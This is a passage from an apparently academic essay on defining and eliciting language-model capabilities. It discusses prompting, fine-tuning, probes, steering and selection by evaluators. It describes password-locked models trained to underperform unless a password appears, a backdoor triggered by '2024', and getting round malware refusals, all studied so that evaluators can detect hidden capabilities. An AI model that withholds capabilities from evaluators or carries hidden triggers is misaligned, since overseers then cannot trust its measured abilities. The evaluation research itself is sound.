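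Some prompts fall between asking a plain question and giving the answer to copy. For example, a prompt might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5, and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. The prompt can include more or less of this calculation.

| The prompt adds | The model still has to |
|---|---|
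| Nothing | Find a method and carry it out |
| "Work step by step" | Find a method and carry it out |
| "Count each group, then subtract the overlap" | Work out 333, 200 and 66, and combine them |
| The numbers 333, 200 and 66 | Add two numbers and subtract a third |
| The answer, 467 | Copy it |

The views differ on which rows count as elicitation. The orthodox analysis accepts every row. Harding and Sharadin accept the second row but reject prompts whose contents the model merely repeats, so they stop somewhere before the last row. Kim and colleagues treated a better search procedure as giving a model access to evidence it could not otherwise reach, so they would presumably stop before the intermediate results. Someone who thinks scaffolds create capabilities could stop after the second row, since the prompt supplies the method from the third row onwards.

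In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested how intermediate results in the prompt affect 12 multimodal models, which read images or video as well as text. They broke 10 tasks into 46 smaller steps and worked out which steps depended on which. They tested each dependent step without help, then with correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and then with wrong answers.

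On the tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive, supplying correct earlier answers raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.72 and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, it removed 25% to 28% of the errors. In one task, supplying a single intermediate answer raised accuracy on the final question from 0.27 to 0.65.

Hu and colleagues use "intrinsic capability" to mean a model's accuracy when it is given correct earlier answers. This measures capability on only the last step of the task. A model that scores 0.72 when given the correct results of looking and measuring still scores 0.41 on the whole task as a user would present it.

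The wrong answers in the prompt made models worse at perception and spatial tasks, as one would expect, but improved accuracy on the cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models. The extra text must have helped in some way other than by supplying facts, perhaps by showing the models which questions to consider before answering.

It seems best to describe the capability by what the prompt leaves for the model to do. If the prompt gives the three counts, success shows that the model can add and subtract small numbers. If it gives only the method, success shows that the model can apply a counting method when told which one to use. Both are real capabilities, but the orthodox analysis wrongly credits the model with the whole task in every row.

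The general method remains a hard case. A prompt that describes it may only remind a model that saw this counting method thousands of times in training, but it would teach the method to a model that had never seen it. Fixed weights do not rule out such teaching, because language models can learn from their prompts to some extent, which researchers call in-context learning.

### Every computation is reachable

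Reachability also fails in a more general way. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found one prompt with which an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can carry out any computation that any computer can.

The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program when that program is on its tape. Schuurmans and colleagues used a very small universal machine, with 15 internal states and two symbols.

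They translated this machine into a set of rules that act on a string of symbols. Each rule matches the first two symbols, adds one or two new symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. As the rules are applied repeatedly, later symbols move to the front. The translation needed 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols.

They then wrote the whole rule set into a system prompt, the text placed before every input. At each step, the software sends the model this prompt and the next two symbols. The model replies with the symbols that the matching rule requires, and the software adds them to the end of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues tested all 2,027 cases, and the model got every one right. They had set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds, so they could treat the model as always giving the same reply to the same input. On that assumption, every step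 of a computation will be correct, however long it runs.

The result depends on an unusual way of running the model. Ordinarily, each new token goes right after the text the model has just read, and the model's context length limits how much it can read at once. Here the model reads only two symbols at a time, and its reply goes to the end of a string that may be far longer than its context. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as an extended form of decoding and say that the model needs no external help. But software has to store the string and feed it to the model, and that software looks a lot like a scaffold.

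The proof also requires every call to the model to be correct. Moving the machine's reading position one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls, where n is the length of the string, which comes to 980,400 calls for a string of 100 symbols. If the model made an average of one mistake per million calls, a single move to the right would go wrong about 62% of the time.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem about a transformer designed for the purpose rather than an existing model. This transformer has a vocabulary of 23 tokens and can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a tiny language with instructions to move left or right along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another line, or halt. The model executes the program by writing each step in its chain of reasoning, and it rereads these steps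 to work out what the tape contains.

Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, unlimited reasoning length, and a simplified attention mechanism that considers only the best-matching earlier positions. Their theorem is therefore about what a transformer could be, not about the models people use.

Here, the prompt carries the answer by supplying a procedure, which can contain everything needed to do the task without containing any of the answers. The prompt can't list the answers for every input, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The software that encodes the input and reads off the output can't be solving the task either, because it runs too quickly.

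If Gemini 1.5 Pro can run any program, it can run a chess program that beats every human player, though extremely slowly. Since the decoding rule is one of the background conditions, there are conditions under which the model reliably plays superhuman chess. The orthodox analysis therefore implies that it has that capability, along with every other skill that anyone could write a program for.

In this case the model only looks up entries in a table of 2,027 rules. Gai and colleagues' scaffold, which finds routes through a network by asking a model about one arrow at a time, divides the work in a similar way. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same kind of decoding. This sort of universality requires very little of a model, since a 4-gram model chooses each token by looking up the previous three in a table.

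Schuurmans and colleagues offer the "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a randomly initialised language model is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to humans. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports that even small untrained models can perform universal computation. A trained model can do this by following instructions in ordinary language, but an untrained one needs a specially constructed codebook that translates the computation's symbols into model inputs.

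If so, reachability does not distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. Training changes how easily people can elicit a computation and what language they can use to do it. Several revisions of the criterion restrict which prompts count in order to capture this difference.

### Limiting the length of the prompt

The most obvious restriction is a cap on prompt length, which raises the question of what a short prompt can do. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. The prompt is the input, and the problem is to find which outputs it can force.

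Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output, so the number of prompts limits the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so 20-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁹⁰⁰ of those texts. If a 20-token prompt makes a model write a working 200-token program, nearly all the information that distinguishes this program from other texts must have come from the weights. This doesn't hold for a prompt as long as the output, because it can contain the output. Counting also doesn't rule out forcing any single next token, since there are only 100,000 of those.

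The same reasoning gives a rough way to compare the information in a prompt with the information in the solution. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits. The answer to the question about multiples of 3 and 5 is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. If a tester picks a hint from a list of 16 standard counting techniques, the hint carries 4 bits.

A guesser who can do no mathematics could still agree on a code with the tester in advance. With h bits of help, this guesser would be right with a probability of at most 2ʰ/1,001, capped at 100%.

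| The prompt adds | Information, at most | Best a guesser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| One of 16 techniques | 4 bits | 1.6% |
| The numbers 333, 200 and 66 | 30 bits | 100% |
| The answer, 467 | 10 bits | 100% |

If a model given the 4-bit hint answers 80% of such questions correctly, it has clearly contributed something, because guessing with the hint would succeed at most 1.6% of the time. With the last two prompts, the comparison can't show that the model contributed anything. The comparison understates the model's contribution in the third row, where the model still has to do a small calculation. The bits are an upper limit on what the prompt supplied, which may be much less.

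A limited number of extra tries can also replace a short hint. If the model chose one of the 16 techniques at random and then followed its own choice as well as it follows the tester's, it would succeed at least 80%/16 = 5% of the time, and fourteen tries would give it at least an even chance. A hint of h bits therefore reduces the number of tries needed by at most a factor of 2ʰ, so a criterion that allows short hints is close to one that allows a modest number of samples.

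A cap on prompt length has three weaknesses. The first is that it can't exclude short answers. The answer "57" is one or two tokens long, so any cap that leaves room for a question also leaves room for the answer. A cap relative to the length of the solution works better, but only for tasks with long solutions, such as programs and proofs.

A cap would also have to cover all the text that goes into the model during the task, including the text the software keeps between calls. The system prompt of Schuurmans and colleagues is long, since even one copy of the rules takes more than 12,000 tokens, but it does not contain the chess program. The model receives the program two symbols at a time over an enormous number of calls, so each call contains only a small part of it.

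The number of bits in a hint is a poor measure of how hard the hint was to find. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. The hint "Prove the conjecture for semistable curves" is only a few words long, but mathematicians took centuries to find that approach, and Andrew Wiles then needed years to carry it out. A model that proved the theorem given this hint would deserve a great deal of credit, although perhaps not for the whole proof.

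### Prompts that know nothing about the task

Another way to fix the definition is to allow prompts of any length, as long as they contain no information specific to the task. This allows "Work step by step" but excludes a prompt that contains the answer.

Unfortunately, the system prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro a universal computer also passes this test. It contains the rules of one small machine and is the same whether the machine plays chess or sorts a list. All the information about chess is in the input. A tester could apply the same test to the input, but the input has to contain the question, so the tester would have to decide which parts are the question and which are help.

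Suppose a model fails a set of questions in some branch of mathematics but gets them right with a whole textbook on the subject in its prompt. The book was written without these questions in mind, so it is not specific to them the way an answer would be. Yet it seems odd to say that the capability was already latent, just as it would be odd to say this of a student who passes an exam after reading the book.

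Specificity is also a matter of degree. Subtracting the overlap applies to thousands of counting problems but not to most mathematics. Kim and colleagues' harness used its second search to look up the name found in the first, following a rule that suited a whole family of questions and didn't mention films. A tester can make the restriction precise by fixing the prompt before choosing the task and using it for many tasks. This is a sensible way to measure what a model does with little help, but it doesn't determine which prompts would have been fair for a particular task.

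### Prompts found without an answer key

One can also restrict how people find the prompt. If they try many prompts and keep the one that scores best against the correct answers, some of the success comes from the search.

Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 50 yes/no questions and guesses afresh under every prompt. It gets 25 right on average, but someone who tries 1,000 prompts has about a 73% chance of finding at least one that scores 36 (72%) or higher. That prompt would look like a successful elicitation, but it would average 50% on new questions. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes the everyday version of this as "manual overfitting", in which a person rewrites a prompt until it works on a few examples and never checks it on others.

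Fresh questions expose this kind of luck, but they don't show where the content of a successful prompt came from. A search that uses an answer key for the practice questions may find a method that works on new ones but was absent from the model. An evolutionary search over prompts, guided by an evaluator, raises this problem on a larger scale. A person who already knows how to solve the task can also supply a method without looking at any answers. A strict version would therefore have to exclude prompts by experts, which seems excessive when the expert has only rephrased the question.

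The restriction fits well with a related claim, about what a person can do by using a model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this from what the model itself can do, and give the example of inexperienced programmers who use a model to create malware. Such a programmer can't write a prompt that contains the solution, because he doesn't know it. The model's response to a prompt that only an expert could have written is therefore poor evidence of what it would give him, though it may be good evidence of what it would give the expert.

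### Success over a distribution of prompts

The most thorough repair replaces "some prompt" with an average over many. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give such a definition in support of what they call the Master Key Hypothesis, the idea that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's internal states, and that it is possible to transfer this direction from one model to another. They say that a capability is present in a model M if

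$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\; p\sim \mathcal P_M}\big[m(M;q,p)\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here q is a query from a distribution Q, p is a prompt from a distribution 𝒫 that can differ between models, and m measures success, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average has to be well above a baseline τ and stay there under small changes in the wording of the queries and prompts.

This definition limits the influence of unusual prompts. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time under 99 ordinary prompts and 95% of the time under one peculiar prompt. If all 100 are equally likely, the average is about 11%. The model therefore has the capability under the orthodox analysis but lacks it under this definition if the threshold is, say, 50%. Prompts that contain the answer, or the rules of a universal machine, hardly affect the average unless they make up a large share of the distribution.

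Whether the capability counts as present now depends on the choice of prompt distribution. Suppose another model is right 20% of the time when asked directly and 80% of the time when asked to reason step by step. With a threshold of 50%, the capability is present only if at least half the prompts ask for steps. The model's weights don't determine what share of such prompts is normal, so someone has to decide.

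Balasubramanian and colleagues also distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal states as it runs, without changing the weights. Whether a capability is present depends on the average over prompts, but "can bring out" again seems to require only that some prompt or vector exists. On that reading, Gemini 1.5 Pro would lack no capability that a program could provide, since one prompt lets it run any program.

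Their own experiments stay far from that extreme. They took a direction that represented step-by-step reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, even though the prompt didn't ask it to reason in steps. A further-trained version of the smaller model scored 18.2% when asked to reason in steps. They extracted the direction without using any correct answers, although they chose settings such as the strength of the intervention on a separate development set. A single general direction could hardly contain the answers to a benchmark of varied problems, so the smaller model probably already had much of what it needed.

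In the same work, Balasubramanian and colleagues give a second definition, based on how much further training improves a capability. They call a capability non-atomic if training raises its average performance substantially, and say that behaviour already present cannot explain the gain. The skill that Yue and colleagues measured on MATH500 would count as non-atomic, because training more than doubled the single-try score. Yet the base model could already solve nearly all of those problems within 256 tries. An average success rate can't show whether training added a behaviour or made it more frequent.

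Averaging over prompts also blurs the distinction between competence and performance, and Balasubramanian and colleagues use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably. A model trained to refuse requests for malware may lack the capability when averaged over ordinary users' prompts, but have it when averaged over the prompts of people trying to get round the refusals. Both results can help someone decide whether to release the model, but it would be strange to conclude that the model gains and loses the skill depending on who writes the prompts.

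## Success if the model tried, and evidence from its weights

A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, just as someone who declines to sing at a party may sing well. Philosophers have long explained such cases by saying that a person can do whatever she would succeed at if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, who trace this idea back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910, adapt it to language models. They draw on the conditional account of "can" that Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan develop in *Agentive Modals* (2017).

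Their definition adds one condition to the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do whatever it does reliably under some background conditions B:

$$M \text{ is able to } \varphi_c \iff \exists B:\ \text{under } B,\ \text{reliably across } q,\ \text{if } M \text{ tries to } \varphi_c,\ \text{then } M \text{ succeeds}$$

Answers that the model gives when it isn't trying now count neither for it nor against it.

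### What trying means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't claim that models have intentions. A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so they test for trying by changing the input. If the model is trying, its output should change when the input changes in ways that matter for the task, and otherwise stay the same.

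Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. The tester replaces 23 with 24 and expects a different answer, then asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" and expects 57 again. If the model meets both expectations, it counts as trying to add. Its answer to 24 + 34 doesn't have to be right, because a model can try and fail.

The test handles the case where a user first tells the model to output 57 whatever he asks. The model also prints 57 for 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. If the user instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may print 57 by luck, but writing "plus" instead of "+" will usually produce some other number. The model fails the test here too, because a change that shouldn't matter changed the answer.

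A prompt that contains a table of all 8,100 sums is harder to exclude, because a model that looks up the right row passes both checks. To catch this, the tester has to change something that affects looking up but not adding. For example, if the tester replaces the table's entry for 23 + 34 with 99, a model that copies from the table will print 99. This works if the tester suspects the shortcut, but the same kind of change would also count against a model that adds by following a written method in its prompt, since altering the method alters the answer. Yet that model is still adding, just as a child who uses a written method is. So the tester still has to decide how much a prompt may supply, now by deciding which changes to the prompt should affect the answer.

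UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, gives a new output almost every time the tester rewords a question, so it is hardly ever trying to do anything. If it never tries to add, it never tries and fails, so the conditional has no exceptions. Read literally, the definition would then imply that UNIFORM has every ability.

Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure discards outputs that fail the test for trying, and they warn that the result means little if the model tries only on a very narrow range of queries. With enough queries, UNIFORM also fails outright. If answers are one token long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM will by chance give the same answer to two wordings of a query about once in 100,000 queries, and only about one in 100,000 of those repeated answers will be correct.

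Harding and Sharadin suggest that a few worked examples partly work by getting the model to try the intended task, while a request to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. They describe training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, as mainly reducing how often models try to comply. The model would still succeed if it tried, so it keeps the capability.

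### Where the conditional breaks down

The test requires the same output after an irrelevant change to the input. This works better for arithmetic than for poetry, because a model asked for a poem in slightly different words will write a different poem. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a related difficulty with tasks such as translation, where every change to the input may matter. They also note that no behavioural test can separate two skills that always lead to the same outputs, and that determining what a model is trying to do may require examining its internals.

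A more basic problem arises if training against harmful outputs works perfectly, so that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Someone can also have an ability even though she would fail if she tried. For example, a good dancer may flail whenever she tries to dance because trying makes her nervous.

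Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's version of the analysis handles both cases. A person is able to dance if some action is practically available to her and, if she tried it, she would typically dance. The nervous dancer might manage this by trying to follow her partner. Harding and Sharadin propose measuring an action's availability to a text model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as doing it. No action that leads to hate speech is available to the perfect refuser, so it lacks the ability.

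This gives a sensible verdict, but it brings back the question of how small a probability must be to count as zero. It is also hard to reconcile with one of their footnotes, where they say that if a little further training makes a model succeed at a task, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Suppose ten examples were enough to make the perfect refuser write hate speech. By the footnote's reasoning, this would be evidence that it had the ability all along, but under the amended definition it did not.

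Researchers can study a frozen model by training a copy of it further on a few examples (fine-tuning) and measuring what the copy can do. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned copy as a different model, so its success is evidence about the original only if the training didn't supply the capability.

### Capabilities hidden behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden capabilities, researchers need models that certainly have some. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes how to make them. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included writing code, solving problems from the MATH benchmark, explaining mistakes in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

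They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. Worked examples in the prompt and simple jailbreaks didn't help, and guesses at the password helped only when they were very close. Fine-tuning worked far better. On the tasks that require long answers, a single good demonstration, usually written by GPT-4, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains so little information.

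A single solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of other mathematics problems, so it must mostly have activated an ability the model already had. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, which supports this conclusion. When the researchers locked one model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one usually restored the other as well, even when each had its own password.

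Before training the strong models to imitate the weak ones, the researchers had trained the weak models on the strong models' answers to a tenth of the problems (about 1,250 for MATH), and the weak models remained much worse. This is a rough control, because a 1-billion-parameter model may learn more slowly than a larger one, but it suggests that good answers alone aren't enough to teach the skill.

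Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor or hard to imitate. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but below their own level with the password, however many answers they saw. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the model up to its level with the password, but fine-tuning on samples from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate did.

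The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding performance if the model's visible performance was good enough at the start. When the model started out imitating one that was very bad at mathematics, it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce, and the results on MATH were worse. When its visible behaviour was to draw tokens from a fixed random distribution, much as UNIFORM does, reinforcement learning failed.

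Password-locked models differ from models whose capabilities are hidden for natural reasons. The researchers had recently trained the strong behaviour into them, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. To check this, they trained small 18-million-parameter models from scratch on a toy task of applying a sequence of functions, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked after their initial training, but the number was still small.

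The experiments measure how often fine-tuning misses a capability that is present. They don't measure how often it succeeds on a model that lacked the capability, because every locked model had it by construction.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

Researchers can also look for a capability in the computations that produce a model's output. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. A probe is a small separate program trained to extract a particular piece of information from these numbers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models encode more facts than they express in their outputs.

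They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which record label an artist belongs to. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. Gekhman and colleagues then measured how well a scoring method S ranks the candidate answers. A model's knowledge of a question q is the share of pairs, each made of one correct answer a and one wrong answer ã, in which the correct answer scores higher:

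$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs, and 𝕀 is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Some scoring methods use only the model's visible probabilities, such as its probability of writing the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method uses a probe of the model's hidden states, which Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

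One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two right ones (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, mostly variations on BMW, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in only three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

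The probe did better than every visible method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe then scored it above every wrong candidate, although it was not among the model's 1,000 answers. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model's probability of writing the reference answer must also be below 1%.

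If these models know the answers, a model can have a latent capability without succeeding within k tries, at least for any k that people would normally use. By the rule of three, a thousand straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3% per try, so they don't rule out the looser criterion, which requires only a nonzero chance of success.

However, the probe may have ranked some answers first by luck. Nine per cent of all questions is about 16% of those on which every sample was wrong, and a random ranking would put the right answer first that often if there were about five wrong candidates. The Volvo question had only four, although questions about spouses and authors probably produced many more. The 16% is therefore much better evidence if the typical list of candidates was long. A probe could also do well by recognising that the wrong answers are implausible, without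 definite knowledge of the right one. Gekhman and colleagues raise this problem for earlier work that classified answers individually, and they think ranking all the candidates for one question makes it less likely.

Even a perfect ranking shows only that the model can recognise the answer, not that it can give it. A student who always picks the right option in a multiple-choice exam may leave the same question blank when there are no options. The difference also matters in practice. Average accuracy was 21.2% with greedy decoding, 22.3% when choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 answers. It would have been 32.0% if the list had always included the correct answer.

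A scaffold could close some of this gap by having the probe score every manufacturer in a directory. The weights would stay the same, and the directory wouldn't show which manufacturer was right, so that fact would have to come from the model. The probe would then have to pick the right manufacturer from thousands of candidates instead of a handful.

### Steering a base model

Probes only read a model's hidden states, but steering changes them, so researchers can see whether the model then does something it otherwise wouldn't. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to find out what base models lack compared with "thinking" models, which developers have trained further to produce long chains of reasoning.

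They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then had the base model write a solution while the thinking model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's hidden states determined which vector to add.

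If the base model solves 40% of problems and the thinking model solves 80%, recovering half of the gap would mean solving 60%. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on school-level and competition mathematics. For the four thinking models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average, although it was applied to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained on another model's written reasoning (distillation), steering recovered only 11% on average. The two smallest recovered essentially nothing, and the two largest recovered 15% to 20%.

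Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation gives it new ones. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning fits Yue and colleagues' finding that base models, given enough tries, can solve most of the problems that models trained with reinforcement learning solve. The vectors are also far too small to contain a new skill in mathematics. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 1,536 numbers, 15 vectors come to about 23,000 numbers, plus a small network that sets how strongly to apply them.

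However, the thinking model reads each problem and chooses the vectors throughout the solution, so it could pass the base model information about that problem. Choosing which 80 of 1,000 tokens to steer, and which of 15 vectors to use, could carry up to about 700 bits, while an answer between 0 and 1,000 needs only 10. Nobody trained the thinking model to send answers this way, and it would be surprising if it did. But the choice of when to backtrack may well depend on having noticed a mistake, and noticing mistakes is a large part of being good at mathematics. The result shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but not whether it could solve the problems on its own.

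Low recovery for the distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have created new mechanisms, or adding a few vectors may be a poor way to reproduce the teacher's style of reasoning in a model that could produce it by other means.

### Recovering or teaching

The main reason to think that fine-tuning can recover reasoning, and not only passwords, is that it can work with few examples. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. The table compares the resulting model, s1-32B, with the original and with a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 using far more examples. The scores are percentages on contest mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

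| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

About half of the answers in the 1,000 examples were wrong, so the model can't have been learning mainly from correct results. Yang infers that strong reasoning was already latent in the weights and that fine-tuning only taught the model to write it out as a chain of thought. He concludes that the first stage of training, on trillions of tokens of text, limits what later training can achieve.

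The first inference is plausible, but it concerns a model that had already been through instruction training, so it isn't direct evidence about what the first stage alone produced. Yang and his collaborators also chose the 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000, and training on the whole pool gave no substantial gain. The 800,000 examples in the last row of the table corresponded to a much higher AIME score. They may have recovered more of what was latent, or they may have taught the model something new, as Venhoff and colleagues' results on distilled models would suggest.

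Yang's broader conclusion depends on the word "elicit". By definition, later training can't elicit a capability that the model doesn't have, but it can add one. In an earlier chapter of his dissertation, he added factual knowledge by continuing to train Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens of text that GPT-4 had written about 265 obscure articles and short books. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions about them, without the source texts in the prompt, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain doesn't count as recovery, because the training text contained the information needed to answer the questions.

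Success after training on a few examples is good evidence that a model already had a skill only when the skill is too complicated to fit into those examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that even GPT-2, an early and weak language model, could probably be trained directly to behave badly whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so success after a few examples would show very little about the original model. By contrast, a few hundred MMLU answers carry at most two bits each, which is far too little to teach the biology and law that the exam covers.

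A clearer criterion is whether the training examples contain the tested facts. Deeb and Roger use it in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) to check whether unlearning methods delete knowledge from a model, as they are supposed to. They fine-tune the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then test it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. For example, learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. If the model gets the second set right, the knowledge must have survived in its weights.

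Redwood Research also describes keeping training and test tasks separate as a way to elicit a capability without teaching it. The drawback is that a model might underperform only on the test tasks, and training on other tasks wouldn't fix that. There was a sign of this with the password-locked models, which recovered little from demonstrations in a subject the researchers had never locked.

This method suits facts better than skills. Practice on some mathematics problems can teach a model a technique that works on others, so success on unseen problems doesn't show that the model had the technique before it practised. Wang and colleagues' models learned single operations and could then carry out longer chains that they had never practised. If another model improved in a similar way, separate test questions would not show whether it had recovered a skill or learned one.

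The amount of change to the weights is a third kind of evidence. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computing power that fine-tuning needs. Yang's run used about seven chip-hours, far less than training a model of that size from scratch. But a small change can also install a simple skill, like the response to "2024", so the figure means little without a comparison. One could apply the same training to a similar model that certainly lacks the capability. If that model needs a thousand times as many examples, most of the skill was probably present in the first one, whereas if it needs only twice as many, most of the skill probably came from the training. This comparison would make latency a matter of degree, and the result would depend on how similar the two models were.

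Fine-tuning may fail to recover a capability that the model has, and Redwood Research gives several reasons why. Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do, or may show a way of working that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, language model agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training them to imitate the humans could therefore discourage a strategy that works for them, and the fine-tuned copy might score lower than the frozen model.

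## What an evaluator adds by selecting among outputs

An evaluator can make an unreliable model reliable without changing its weights, as fine-tuning does, or its prompt, as a hint does, and without writing any of the output itself. In the five-step chain, the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, so only about one complete attempt in 412 is correct. Suppose a program can tell correct chains from incorrect ones without error, and the scaffold samples chains until the program accepts one. With up to 1,231 attempts, the scaffold returns a correct chain 95% of the time and nothing the other 5%, so it never returns a wrong chain.

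The model wrote every word of the chain that the scaffold returns. The evaluator only chose that chain, but the choice can add a little or a lot.

### Selection bits

One measure comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, look at the outcome that a process achieved, and let p be the chance that a random draw would do at least as well. Then

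$$\text{selection bits} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Selecting an output that one draw in two produces takes 1 bit, and selecting one that one draw in a million produces takes about 20. About one draw in 412 produces a correct five-step chain, so selecting it takes log₂412, or about 8.7 bits.

Picking the best of a million samples provides at most about 20 bits, because the chance that at least one of N samples reaches a given quality is no more than N times the chance that a single sample does. An outcome that takes 30 bits, meaning that a single sample reaches it with probability 2^-30, turns up in fewer than one in 1,000 searches of a million samples. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed.

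The number of bits needed to select an output depends on where the random draws come from. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by comparing outcomes with a default distribution. Selecting a 200-token answer that UNIFORM would produce with probability 1 in 10⁹⁸⁸ takes about 3,282 bits measured against UNIFORM, but 8.7 bits measured against the model's own outputs. On this accounting, the weights supply more than 99% of the selection and the evaluator supplies the rest.

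That comparison overstates how much the weights contribute, because most of the 3,282 bits only separate ordinary text from gibberish. A weaker language model is a fairer baseline. If it writes a correct chain once in a million attempts, the stronger weights contribute about 11 bits and the evaluator still contributes 8.7.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of tries. The objection matters here because the same 8.7 bits can take many tries or few.

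### Checking the end or checking each step

If a model gets each step of a five-step chain right with probability 0.3 and the evaluator checks only complete chains, the model writes about 412 chains on average to get a correct one, or about 2,058 steps. If the evaluator checks each step as the model writes it, and the model retries only the wrong ones, each step takes 1/0.3 attempts on average, so all five take about 17.

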